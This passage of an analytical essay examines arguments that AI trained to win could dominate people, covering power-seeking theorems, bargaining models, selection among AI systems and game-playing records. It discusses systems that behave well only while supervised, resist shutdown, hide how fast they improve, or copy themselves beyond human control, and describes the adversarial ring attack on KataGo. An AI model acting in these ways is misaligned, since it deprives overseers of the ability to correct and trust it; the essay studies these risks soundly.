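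His design makes this outcome likely. The human agent can't respond to the AI agent, and each agent's reward depends on where both of them stand, so an AI agent that moves towards its own goal tends to interfere with the human agent's. Agents that could pursue their goals in separate places would presumably conflict less. Still, the simulations give a reason to doubt that removing the competitive objective would be enough to stop agents from competing.

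### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which could explain why people would struggle to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Power in these theorems also means only a better position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

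He also proposes a variation on the fork in which the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the hallway still has three doors, then by the same counting argument the robot goes to Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100. If that is correct, people could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if the argument fails because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Either way, the prediction depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, which seems to me the most damaging of these points.

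Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped these values, he would be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that lead to crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because he didn't acquire his values at random. Training doesn't produce values at random either, so counting the goals that a system trained to win might have had can't show that it will seek power. But if its designers rewarded it for an opponent's losses, that reward is itself a reason for alarm.

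Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that very intelligent agents may prefer to keep their options open. Gallow doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, because a world with fewer independent agents to interact with might offer fewer options. He also warns against defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Power in that sense is useful by definition, so we can't use its usefulness to predict how agents will behave.

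Tarsney defends a limited version of the instrumental argument. He considers an agent whose goals are generated at random, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite. If one choice keeps open every outcome that another does and adds more, the agent is more likely to take it. If the choice expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will even accept some risk to gain those options. Suppose the agent values its present position at 0.6, a more powerful position at 0.8, and a failed attempt to gain power at 0. It should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 25 percent, because at exactly 25 percent the expected value of trying is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as that of its present position.

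Most real choices close some options while opening others, and in those cases, which choice leaves more options may not predict what an agent will do. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A and a 1/3 chance of outcome B. Going down lets the agent choose between two gambles, one with a 1/3 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of B, and the other with a 1/6 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. A third outcome has a 1/6 chance in every case. An agent that prefers A goes up and one that prefers B goes down, so the two directions are equally likely, even though going down offers more gambles.

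He concludes that the usefulness of power may not help much in predicting behaviour, except for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option a weaker position offers, so it would face no trade-off. The theory therefore helps most in predicting what a system already close to dominating people would do, and much less in predicting whether a system would start trying to dominate them.

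### What a system trained to win would learn to pursue

Most of these results describe agents that choose the best action for some goal, but training doesn't produce such agents. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three sources of error. The model may be unable to represent the best policy, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best available settings. Turner has since criticised his own earlier framing. According to a warning at the top of Stavrianos's post, treating a reward function as specifying a system's goals is a misconception, because rewards only shape the system during training.

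Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency doesn't require optimal choices. The decision procedure only has to be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its target redirects it to different outcomes. At the fork, a clumsy robot that heads for whichever final state someone marks will still usually enter the hallway, because three of the four states that could be marked are there.

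In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) added training to the model. They assumed that the agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. For example, if the robot never reached the fork in training, its training rewards leave the values of the four final states open, and the three-in-four count applies again. Thorstad's objection also applies again, because the count is informative only if training is about equally likely to produce each compatible goal.

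Researchers have observed goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in other environments. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and in other environments it cut them all down.

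A program trained on one board game could in principle have learned to win that game, to win any contest, or to leave its opponent with as few moves as possible. All three might produce much the same play and earn much the same reward. The difference hardly matters on the board, but it would matter for a system trained on hundreds of different contests that could also act outside them. Maier and colleagues note that deep learning favours simple solutions, and "beat the other side" may be simpler than hundreds of separate rules. However, the documented cases don't favour this outcome in particular. The key collector learned a narrow habit rather than a broader goal. A general drive to win is one possible result of competitive training, but theory doesn't establish that it is the likely one.

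Thorstad thinks such failures become less likely as systems learn from broader data. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what it would do under pressure to score well.

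In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and his co-authors argue that a system with a misaligned goal might behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The reward for behaving well would then reinforce the misaligned goal. Good behaviour in training therefore wouldn't show whether a system shares people's values or is waiting for supervision to end. The argument assumes that the system already has such a goal and can tell training from deployment.

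### From being stronger to dominating

A system that pursued a goal outside its contest and was stronger than the people in its way might still prefer a deal to a fight. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon made the standard version of this argument about war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose the total at stake is 1, the system would win a fight with probability 0.9, and fighting reduces what each side ends up with by 0.15. The system can then expect 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 from a fight, and people can expect 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. The system should accept any deal that gives it at least 0.75, and people would be better off with nothing than with a fight. Many deals would therefore be better for both sides than fighting, but people can't expect to keep more than 0.25.

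In general, the most that people can keep is their chance of winning plus the damage the system would suffer in a fight. Here 0.10 of their share comes from their chance of winning and 0.15 from the damage they could do. A side that would almost certainly lose can still protect itself if it can do enough damage to the winner, which is close to Zador's point about retaliation. If the system were certain to win without suffering any damage, people would keep only what it chose to leave them.

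Now suppose the system also values human loss, so its payoff is its own result minus w times the people's result, where w is the weight it gives to their loss. A deal that gives the system a share x is worth x − w(1 − x) to it, and a fight is worth 0.75 + 0.05w. It will accept the deal only if x is at least (0.75 + 1.05w)/(1 + w).

| Weight on human loss (w) | Smallest share the system accepts | Most that people can keep |
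| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| More than 5 | No possible deal | No possible deal |

Above a weight of 5, the system would rather fight than take everything peacefully, because a fight leaves people even worse off than losing everything. If human loss is all it values, the interaction is zero-sum, so any deal that people prefer to fighting is worse for the system than fighting. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss has this structure within a game. If a system carried the same structure into its dealings with people, it would have no reason to compromise, unlike a system that only wanted resources.

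Deals can also fail between sides that have no interest in hurting each other. Suppose a fight would cost each side 0.15 of the total at stake, and the system puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while people put the system's chance at 0.4. The system expects 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 from a fight and people expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so each side demands at least that much. The demands add up to 1.2, so no division satisfies both. With these costs, this happens whenever the system's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than 0.3 and both sides expect to gain something from a fight.

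Changes in strength cause a different problem. Suppose the system has an even chance of winning today but will have a 0.9 chance next year. People can expect 0.35 from fighting now. The system could promise to leave them 0.4 permanently, which both sides would prefer to a fight today. But next year it could expect 0.75 from breaking the promise and fighting, and only 0.6 from keeping it. If people foresee this and nothing can force the system to keep its promise, they have a reason to attack first, and the system has a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

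The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They propose giving AI systems basic legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from peace. In the original example, people could keep up to 0.45 if trade raised the total from 1 to 1.2 and a fight would forfeit the extra 0.2. The proposal depends on courts that can enforce contracts against the stronger party, but a system with a 0.9 chance of defeating everyone might not obey the courts.

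## Theory: selection among competing AI systems and their makers

People could also lose control if buyers and makers keep copying AI systems with harmful traits, even if no system has learned to seek control. This is the modern form of Butler's prediction.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

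1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions involves genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three. Companies will adapt AI agents to different jobs and give them different limits. Developers reuse designs and data, so new systems resemble old ones even when training starts from scratch. Customers then keep the systems that seem to work. He compares this with web browsers, where Internet Explorer died out and Chrome's rivals came to imitate Chrome.

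The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, gives the size of the effect. Let z measure some trait and w the number of copies that a system leaves behind. If the copies are exact, the average of z changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Suppose half of all shopping assistants exaggerate (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). The exaggerators leave 1.2 copies each and the others 0.8. The average number of copies (w) is 1 and its covariance with z is 0.1, so the share of exaggerators rises from 50 to 60 percent. The increase is the same whether customers enjoy the exaggeration or never notice it.

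The argument so far shows only that some traits will spread, and Hendrycks's next claim, that selfish ones will, is more contested. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, a liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both, but the fluke doesn't intend the ant any harm. Similarly, a business might tell its AI agent "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The first agent can do everything the second can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on the whole. He also expects agents that are awkward to switch off to outlast those that are easy to switch off, and managers to stop checking agents after months without a mistake.

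Hendrycks argues that animals and people help each other because they can return favours, share genes or belong to groups that do better together, and that an AI far more capable than people would have little to gain from them in any of these ways.

The argument that extra options favour less scrupulous agents is weaker than it looks, because using an option can leave a firm worse off. Suppose a firm gains 10 each time its agent breaks a rule, and the authorities catch one offence in 20. If the fine is 100, the firm gains 5 per offence on average, and the less scrupulous agent will spread. If the fine is 300, the firm loses 5 per offence on average, and the agent that never breaks the rule does better.

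### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose a variant makes up 1 percent of all systems, so that its odds against the rest are 1 to 99, and these odds rise by 10 percent each period. After t periods the odds are 1.1ᵗ/99. The variant reaches half the population when this equals 1, which gives

t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

| Period | Share of the population |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
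| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

Halfway to period 48, the variant is still a small minority that people could easily overlook. If a period is a yearly product cycle, they have decades to react, but if it is a week, they have less than a year. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes.

The same arithmetic shows how people could stop the spread. If inspectors remove a tenth of the variant's copies each period, its odds change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the variant slowly dies out. But if a few copies have a feature that hides them from the inspectors, those copies still gain 10 percent per period. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way.

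The calculation assumes a constant advantage, but real advantages often shrink. Exaggeration, for instance, may stop working once most assistants do it and customers learn to discount it. A more accurate or more polite variant with the same advantage would spread just as fast, so the danger depends on what buyers and developers select for, not on how fast selection works.

### Breeding and blind selection

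Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who quote him in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), think that so far AI systems are more like the dog. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but breeders got the gentle, obedient dogs they wanted by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI meets a broad definition of natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which traits survive.

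Boudry and Friederich judge whether an animal or AI system is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. A domesticated animal that escapes and chooses its own mates has gone feral, and an AI system would go feral if it copied itself without permission, as a computer virus does. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing for many generations could become dangerous. They add that domesticated systems could also be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal, as some breeders breed dogs to be vicious.

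Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that people nominally in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines competed hard while flying became much safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks sees the opposite trend in AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, but nobody fully understands the stronger systems that replaced it.

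Airlines had a strong reason to be careful because a crash is obvious and kills their own customers. Selection is less likely to favour safety if buyers can't see a harm or if it falls on someone else. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes. But those breeders could see whether a dog bit people, and their experiments still sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

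Boudry and Friederich also object that an AI system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, much as Ngo's argument assumed a misaligned goal from the start. Their objection doesn't cover Hendrycks's simpler case, in which a system appears more useful than it is. If buyers can't tell the difference, they will spread the misleading system even though it has no hidden motive.

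The biologists and AI researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry reopened the dispute in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they warn that if control over reproduction is imperfect, selection will favor traits that help systems escape it. They therefore want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the Hungarian research network HUN-REN.

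In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that many of their examples are still domesticated evolution, because people define the benchmarks and decide which versions to copy. He is right about who is in control, but a benchmark measures only some traits, so people can still select for behavior they don't want. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat circled for points instead of finishing the race, even though its designers controlled it.

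Several changes would move AI from breeding towards blind selection. The clearest is systems copying themselves onto computers that nobody supervises. Developers could also let software choose which versions to keep based only on profit or a test score. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. This doesn't make selection blind if people still check the results. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that took charge of its own improvement would choose its successors with foresight, so that wouldn't be blind selection either, though it would still be worrying.

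### A market in which nobody checks the answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection by profit alone. Each run had 20 agents, which all used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

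Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market, and the researchers replaced it with a new one. To create the new agent's prompt, a copy of the language model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. It had instructions to vary the prompt but no information about what earned money.

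In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. In a neutral version without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
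| Fine for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent writing 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one writing 160 tokens lasted 17 rounds. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Agents that wrote less of their reasoning tended to get more answers wrong, so a market that charged only for length ended up with agents that were nearly always wrong.

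Nobody told the agents how the market worked or how well they were doing, so they couldn't have planned this outcome, unlike agents that rewrite their own instructions to win bids. The researchers didn't retrain the language model, so the change came entirely from which prompts survived.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral version. That rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more careful, which could explain part of the improvement to 94 percent. That tendency can't explain the fall to 10 percent, so the fall is the better evidence of selection.

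Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, adjusted some settings in a pilot, and didn't let the agents trade or communicate. More importantly, the market that charged for tokens had no buyer who wanted correct answers. Suppose a market charged for tokens and also fined mistakes, and had two kinds of agent based on the final averages. The careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6 percent of the time, and the terse one writes 160 and is wrong 90 percent of the time. With a fine of F, their average charges per answer are 443 + 0.06F and 160 + 0.9F, so the careful agent does better once F is above about 337. The other market's fine of 500 would have been enough. The researchers suggest testing such mixed incentives but haven't done so.

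The experiment supports Hendrycks's view that selection can produce bad conduct without bad intentions. It gives less support to the fear that AI would dominate people, because the agents that won in the market without fines were worse at arithmetic and showed no sign of seeking power. Selection for low cost can make AI either more or less likely to surpass people.

### Losing influence by being replaced

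*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy and elsewhere, even if the AI isn't selfish. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to care what people want. That reason would weaken if machines did most of this work, even if no machine tried to defeat anyone. The machines wouldn't have to surpass the best people, because a system that does a job fairly well at a tenth of the wage may be enough.

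Kulveit and colleagues quote a darker version by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In it, companies automate to act faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually the automated industries can get everything they need from each other and no longer depend on people. Critch and Russell think this would lead to human extinction.

Suppose people run 99 percent of an economy and the other 1 percent is automated. The part people run grows by 2 percent a year, and the automated part grows by 12 percent. The automated part catches up after about 49 years. By then people run only half the economy, but their part has grown to 2.6 times its original size, so they are no poorer. Whether they have lost power depends on who owns the automated part and whether voters can still tax and regulate it. The growth rates also might not last. According to *Why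 do we need social singularity?* (2026), several accounts, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume uninterrupted technological progress.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson contrasts AI that substitutes for people with AI that augments them, by making them more productive or letting them do new things. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day. If a machine can do the same job for 30, an employer has no reason to pay the worker more than 30. Now suppose the machine is useless alone, but with it the worker produces 200. After paying for the machine, the employer and the worker have 170 to divide, and the employer can't get any of it without a worker. That is why Brynjolfsson expects augmentation to leave people with bargaining power.

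He also expects augmentation to create more value overall, but thinks technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate. *The Turing Trap* recommends changing those incentives rather than slowing the technology.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction is vague and that researchers have done too little to test it. The distinction does blur easily. If software lets one accountant do the work of three, it augments her and replaces two colleagues. And if many people could operate the machine in the example above, competition between them may hold wages down even though the machine needs an operator. The paper puts more of the blame on an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation.

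The training objective matters little here, as it did with the factory machines of the 1960s.

### Choices by buyers, firms and governments

Much of the argument from selection depends on choices that people could make differently. Buyers decide whether to check what they are paying for. Firms decide whether to let agents copy themselves and whether to keep a person in charge of important decisions. Governments decide who pays when something goes wrong, and how to tax and distribute the income from automation.

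A firm may reply that it has no real choice. Suppose two rivals can each be careful or cut corners, and the first firm's profits are as follows (the rival's position is the same):

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Firm cuts corners | 4 | 2 |

Each firm earns more by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. A government can change these payoffs. If it fines firms more than 1 for cutting corners, each firm earns more by taking care, whatever the other does. Competition can also produce results that none of the firms planned, as it may when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high.

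Governments compete too, and one that fines its own firms may fear falling behind other countries. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could weaken safety standards in this way. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American policy meant to win such a race could provoke it. The payoffs also depend on what governments believe. If a government thought that cutting corners was likely to make it lose control of its own systems, "winning" would be worth less than 4, and it might choose to be careful without a treaty.

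Hendrycks doesn't claim that the outcome is inevitable. He considers selection certain once the basic conditions hold, but says its strength depends on how fast systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their makers compete. He urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure, and thinks selfish AI is likely if they don't.

His better argument against relying on people's choices is that replacing a system can be very hard once a society depends on it. He gives the example of the internet, which nobody can now shut down and rebuild with better security. Voters and workers who have lost their influence to automation would also find it harder to get the laws changed. The problem is worse because a variant is easiest to remove while it is still rare, when few people would see a reason to remove it.

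## The record: systems trained to beat people at games

Researchers have trained programs to beat people at games for more than thirty years. The record shows how often these programs have surpassed people, which is the first part of the claim. It can't establish that competition was the cause, because few researchers trained the same system on a different objective for comparison.

| System | Game | Reward | Human games | Training | Result against people |
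| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-Gammon (1990s) | Backgammon | Winning | None | 1.5 million games | Lost to a top player by one point over 40 games |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Winning, after imitating experts | Yes | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Winning | None | 3 days; 40 for the strongest version | Played other programs |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | Winning | None | 9 hours (chess) to 13 days (Go) | Played other programs |
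| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, a team battle game | Winning, plus hand-designed points | None | 10 months | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, a war game | Winning, after imitating people | Yes | 44 days | Ranked above 99.8 percent of players |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | Winning chips | None | 8 days | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |

TD-Gammon only roughly matched the best players, and AlphaStar's rank in the top 0.2 percent did not show that it could beat the very best. Pluribus won at six-player poker, where the minimax theorem's guarantee does not apply, so a program can win without that guarantee, at least when its opponents aren't cooperating against it.

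### Newer results, from Stratego to table tennis

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. Each player can arrange them in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, and people stayed ahead of programs that had cost millions of dollars. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the program that ended this lead. Ataraxos learned from self-play and cost a few thousand dollars to train. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces so that the program can search ahead. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

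Many earlier systems needed more than a reward for winning. OpenAI Five also earned points for intermediate achievements, and AlphaStar trained in a league that included agents built to exploit the others. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tested whether a program could do without these additions in Generals.io, an online war game in which players capture territory and try to take each other's base. The program received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it played only against the current version of itself. An untrained program almost never finds a distant base, so training started with the bases a few cells apart and increased the distance in stages.

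After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Captured territory produces more soldiers, so early leads tend to grow. Even so, those two players won 26 and 36 percent of their games, far more than they would have if a slight advantage were enough to win every time.

Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, has not yet surpassed the best human players. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Between February and April 2026 it played eight current or recent professionals and beat seven of them at least once, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Some of these matches had no outside umpires, and all eight players were facing the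 robot for the first time. Miu Hirano, a former world number five who lost to Ace, guessed that it would rank in the top ten among women and around fiftieth among men.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed by dropping human games

In 2017 a version of AlphaGo called Master, which first learned from human games, beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Master lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later. The two programs used the same kind of network and search, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. But Master also relied on some hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the human games may not explain the whole gap.

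*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185, while no person has passed 3,900. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. This win rate is an extrapolation, because a rating as high as AlphaGo Zero's can only come from games between programs.

AlphaGo Zero showed that a program doesn't need human games to become superhuman at Go. Starting with human games doesn't hold a program at the human level either, since Master did so and won every game against Ke Jie. The limit on pure imitation no longer applies once a program also learns from outcomes. More importantly, the lack of an archive of expert play would not stop a machine from learning a contest.

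Learning from outcomes also produces moves that experts would not have suggested. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the poker program Libratus, which beat champions in 2017, made unusually large bets that were not part of the best human play at the time.

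### How people beat a superhuman Go program

In ordinary play, the best Go programs are much stronger than people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, 2–1, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. He said beforehand that nobody could currently beat such a program in an even game, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

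However, people had already found a way to beat KataGo without being better at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to defeat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

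The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. Training this attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, and it played so badly otherwise that human amateurs could beat it.

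Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, then studied the attacker's games and learned the trick. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Elo ratings cannot predict this result, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

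KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. That stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other used a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all of these defences.

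| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The rows differ in the attacker and in how far KataGo searched, so they don't form a trend. A different attacker beat the version trained for nine rounds in 90 percent of games, but in only 42 percent when that version searched 65,536 steps per move. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but searching 10 million steps takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. In some cases, the defences also meant that attackers needed more computation to succeed. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training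 of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical.

This suggests that a machine can surpass people and still be beatable by them. But people had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without finding the ring attack, and the researchers found it only by using another machine and testing at length against a frozen opponent. People who wanted to stop a dangerous system might not have another machine to help them or a frozen copy of the system to test.

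### Teaching a racing program not to ram people

The CoastRunners boat rammed its rivals even though its reward did not depend on beating anyone. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) gave a competitive objective to Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races in a realistic PlayStation driving game, and then had to deal with how it drove.

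They first rewarded the agent for progress along the track and penalized it for leaving the track, hitting walls and losing grip. In a race, this taught it to follow a fast opponent, because it could make plenty of progress that way without risking a crash. So they added a passing reward, which rose when the agent made up distance on a nearby car and fell by the same amount when that car gained on it.

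The researchers also had to penalise collisions, which was difficult because the rules of racing are ambiguous and human stewards judge contact between cars partly by context. When they tried to model blame for collisions more precisely, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. The researchers instead penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for collisions that were probably unacceptable. Versions trained without parts of these penalties were notably more aggressive, and the human judges rejected them as unsportsmanlike.

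The agent's behavior also depended on its opponents in training. An agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Training against copies of itself was not enough either. People may brake a fraction of a second earlier at a difficult corner than the agent would, and an agent used to its own timing would hit them from behind.

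In July 2021, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best drivers by 86 points to 70. After changes to its training, network and practice opponents, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 points to 52. In the final race, it still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one.

This is direct evidence that the reward affects how an AI wins as well as whether it wins. It gives LeCun some support in his dispute with Russell, because the designers noticed the bad conduct and largely corrected it by changing the objective. But their more careful attempts to describe acceptable driving failed, which they discovered only because people who understood racing watched the results. They could also keep retraining because crashes in a video game hurt nobody. A designer whose system first misbehaved in a real contest would have fewer chances to correct it.

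### What happened to human players

After programs surpassed people at Go, people kept playing, started studying with the programs, and improved. *Computers and chess masters* describes several attempts to measure the improvement. Choi and co-authors found that the quality of individual decisions in Go was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning became available. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two percentage points higher. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

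Other changes in those years might have explained the improvement, so Shin and co-authors looked at players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new program. Those players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. This makes it much more likely that the program caused the improvement.

In another study, from 2023, Shin and co-authors found that better decisions went together with more novel play. This suggests that the programs helped people find new strategies as well as avoid mistakes. People also copied the programs, and *Hybrid social learning* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often they choose the same move as a program. Something similar may be starting in table tennis. The Decoder's *Sony AI builds the first robot to reach expert level* reports that Kinjiro Nakamura, a former Olympian, saw Ace play a shot he had thought impossible and said that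 people might be able to play it too.

Being surpassed by programs made Go players better, although nowhere near good enough to catch up. They improved because the programs' owners had a reason to share them and the programs could not prevent this. A company with a superhuman trading system would not necessarily publish it for its rivals to study. The gain for Go players therefore depended less on the training objective than on who controlled the finished program and what they wanted from it.

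### Surpassing people without an opponent

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

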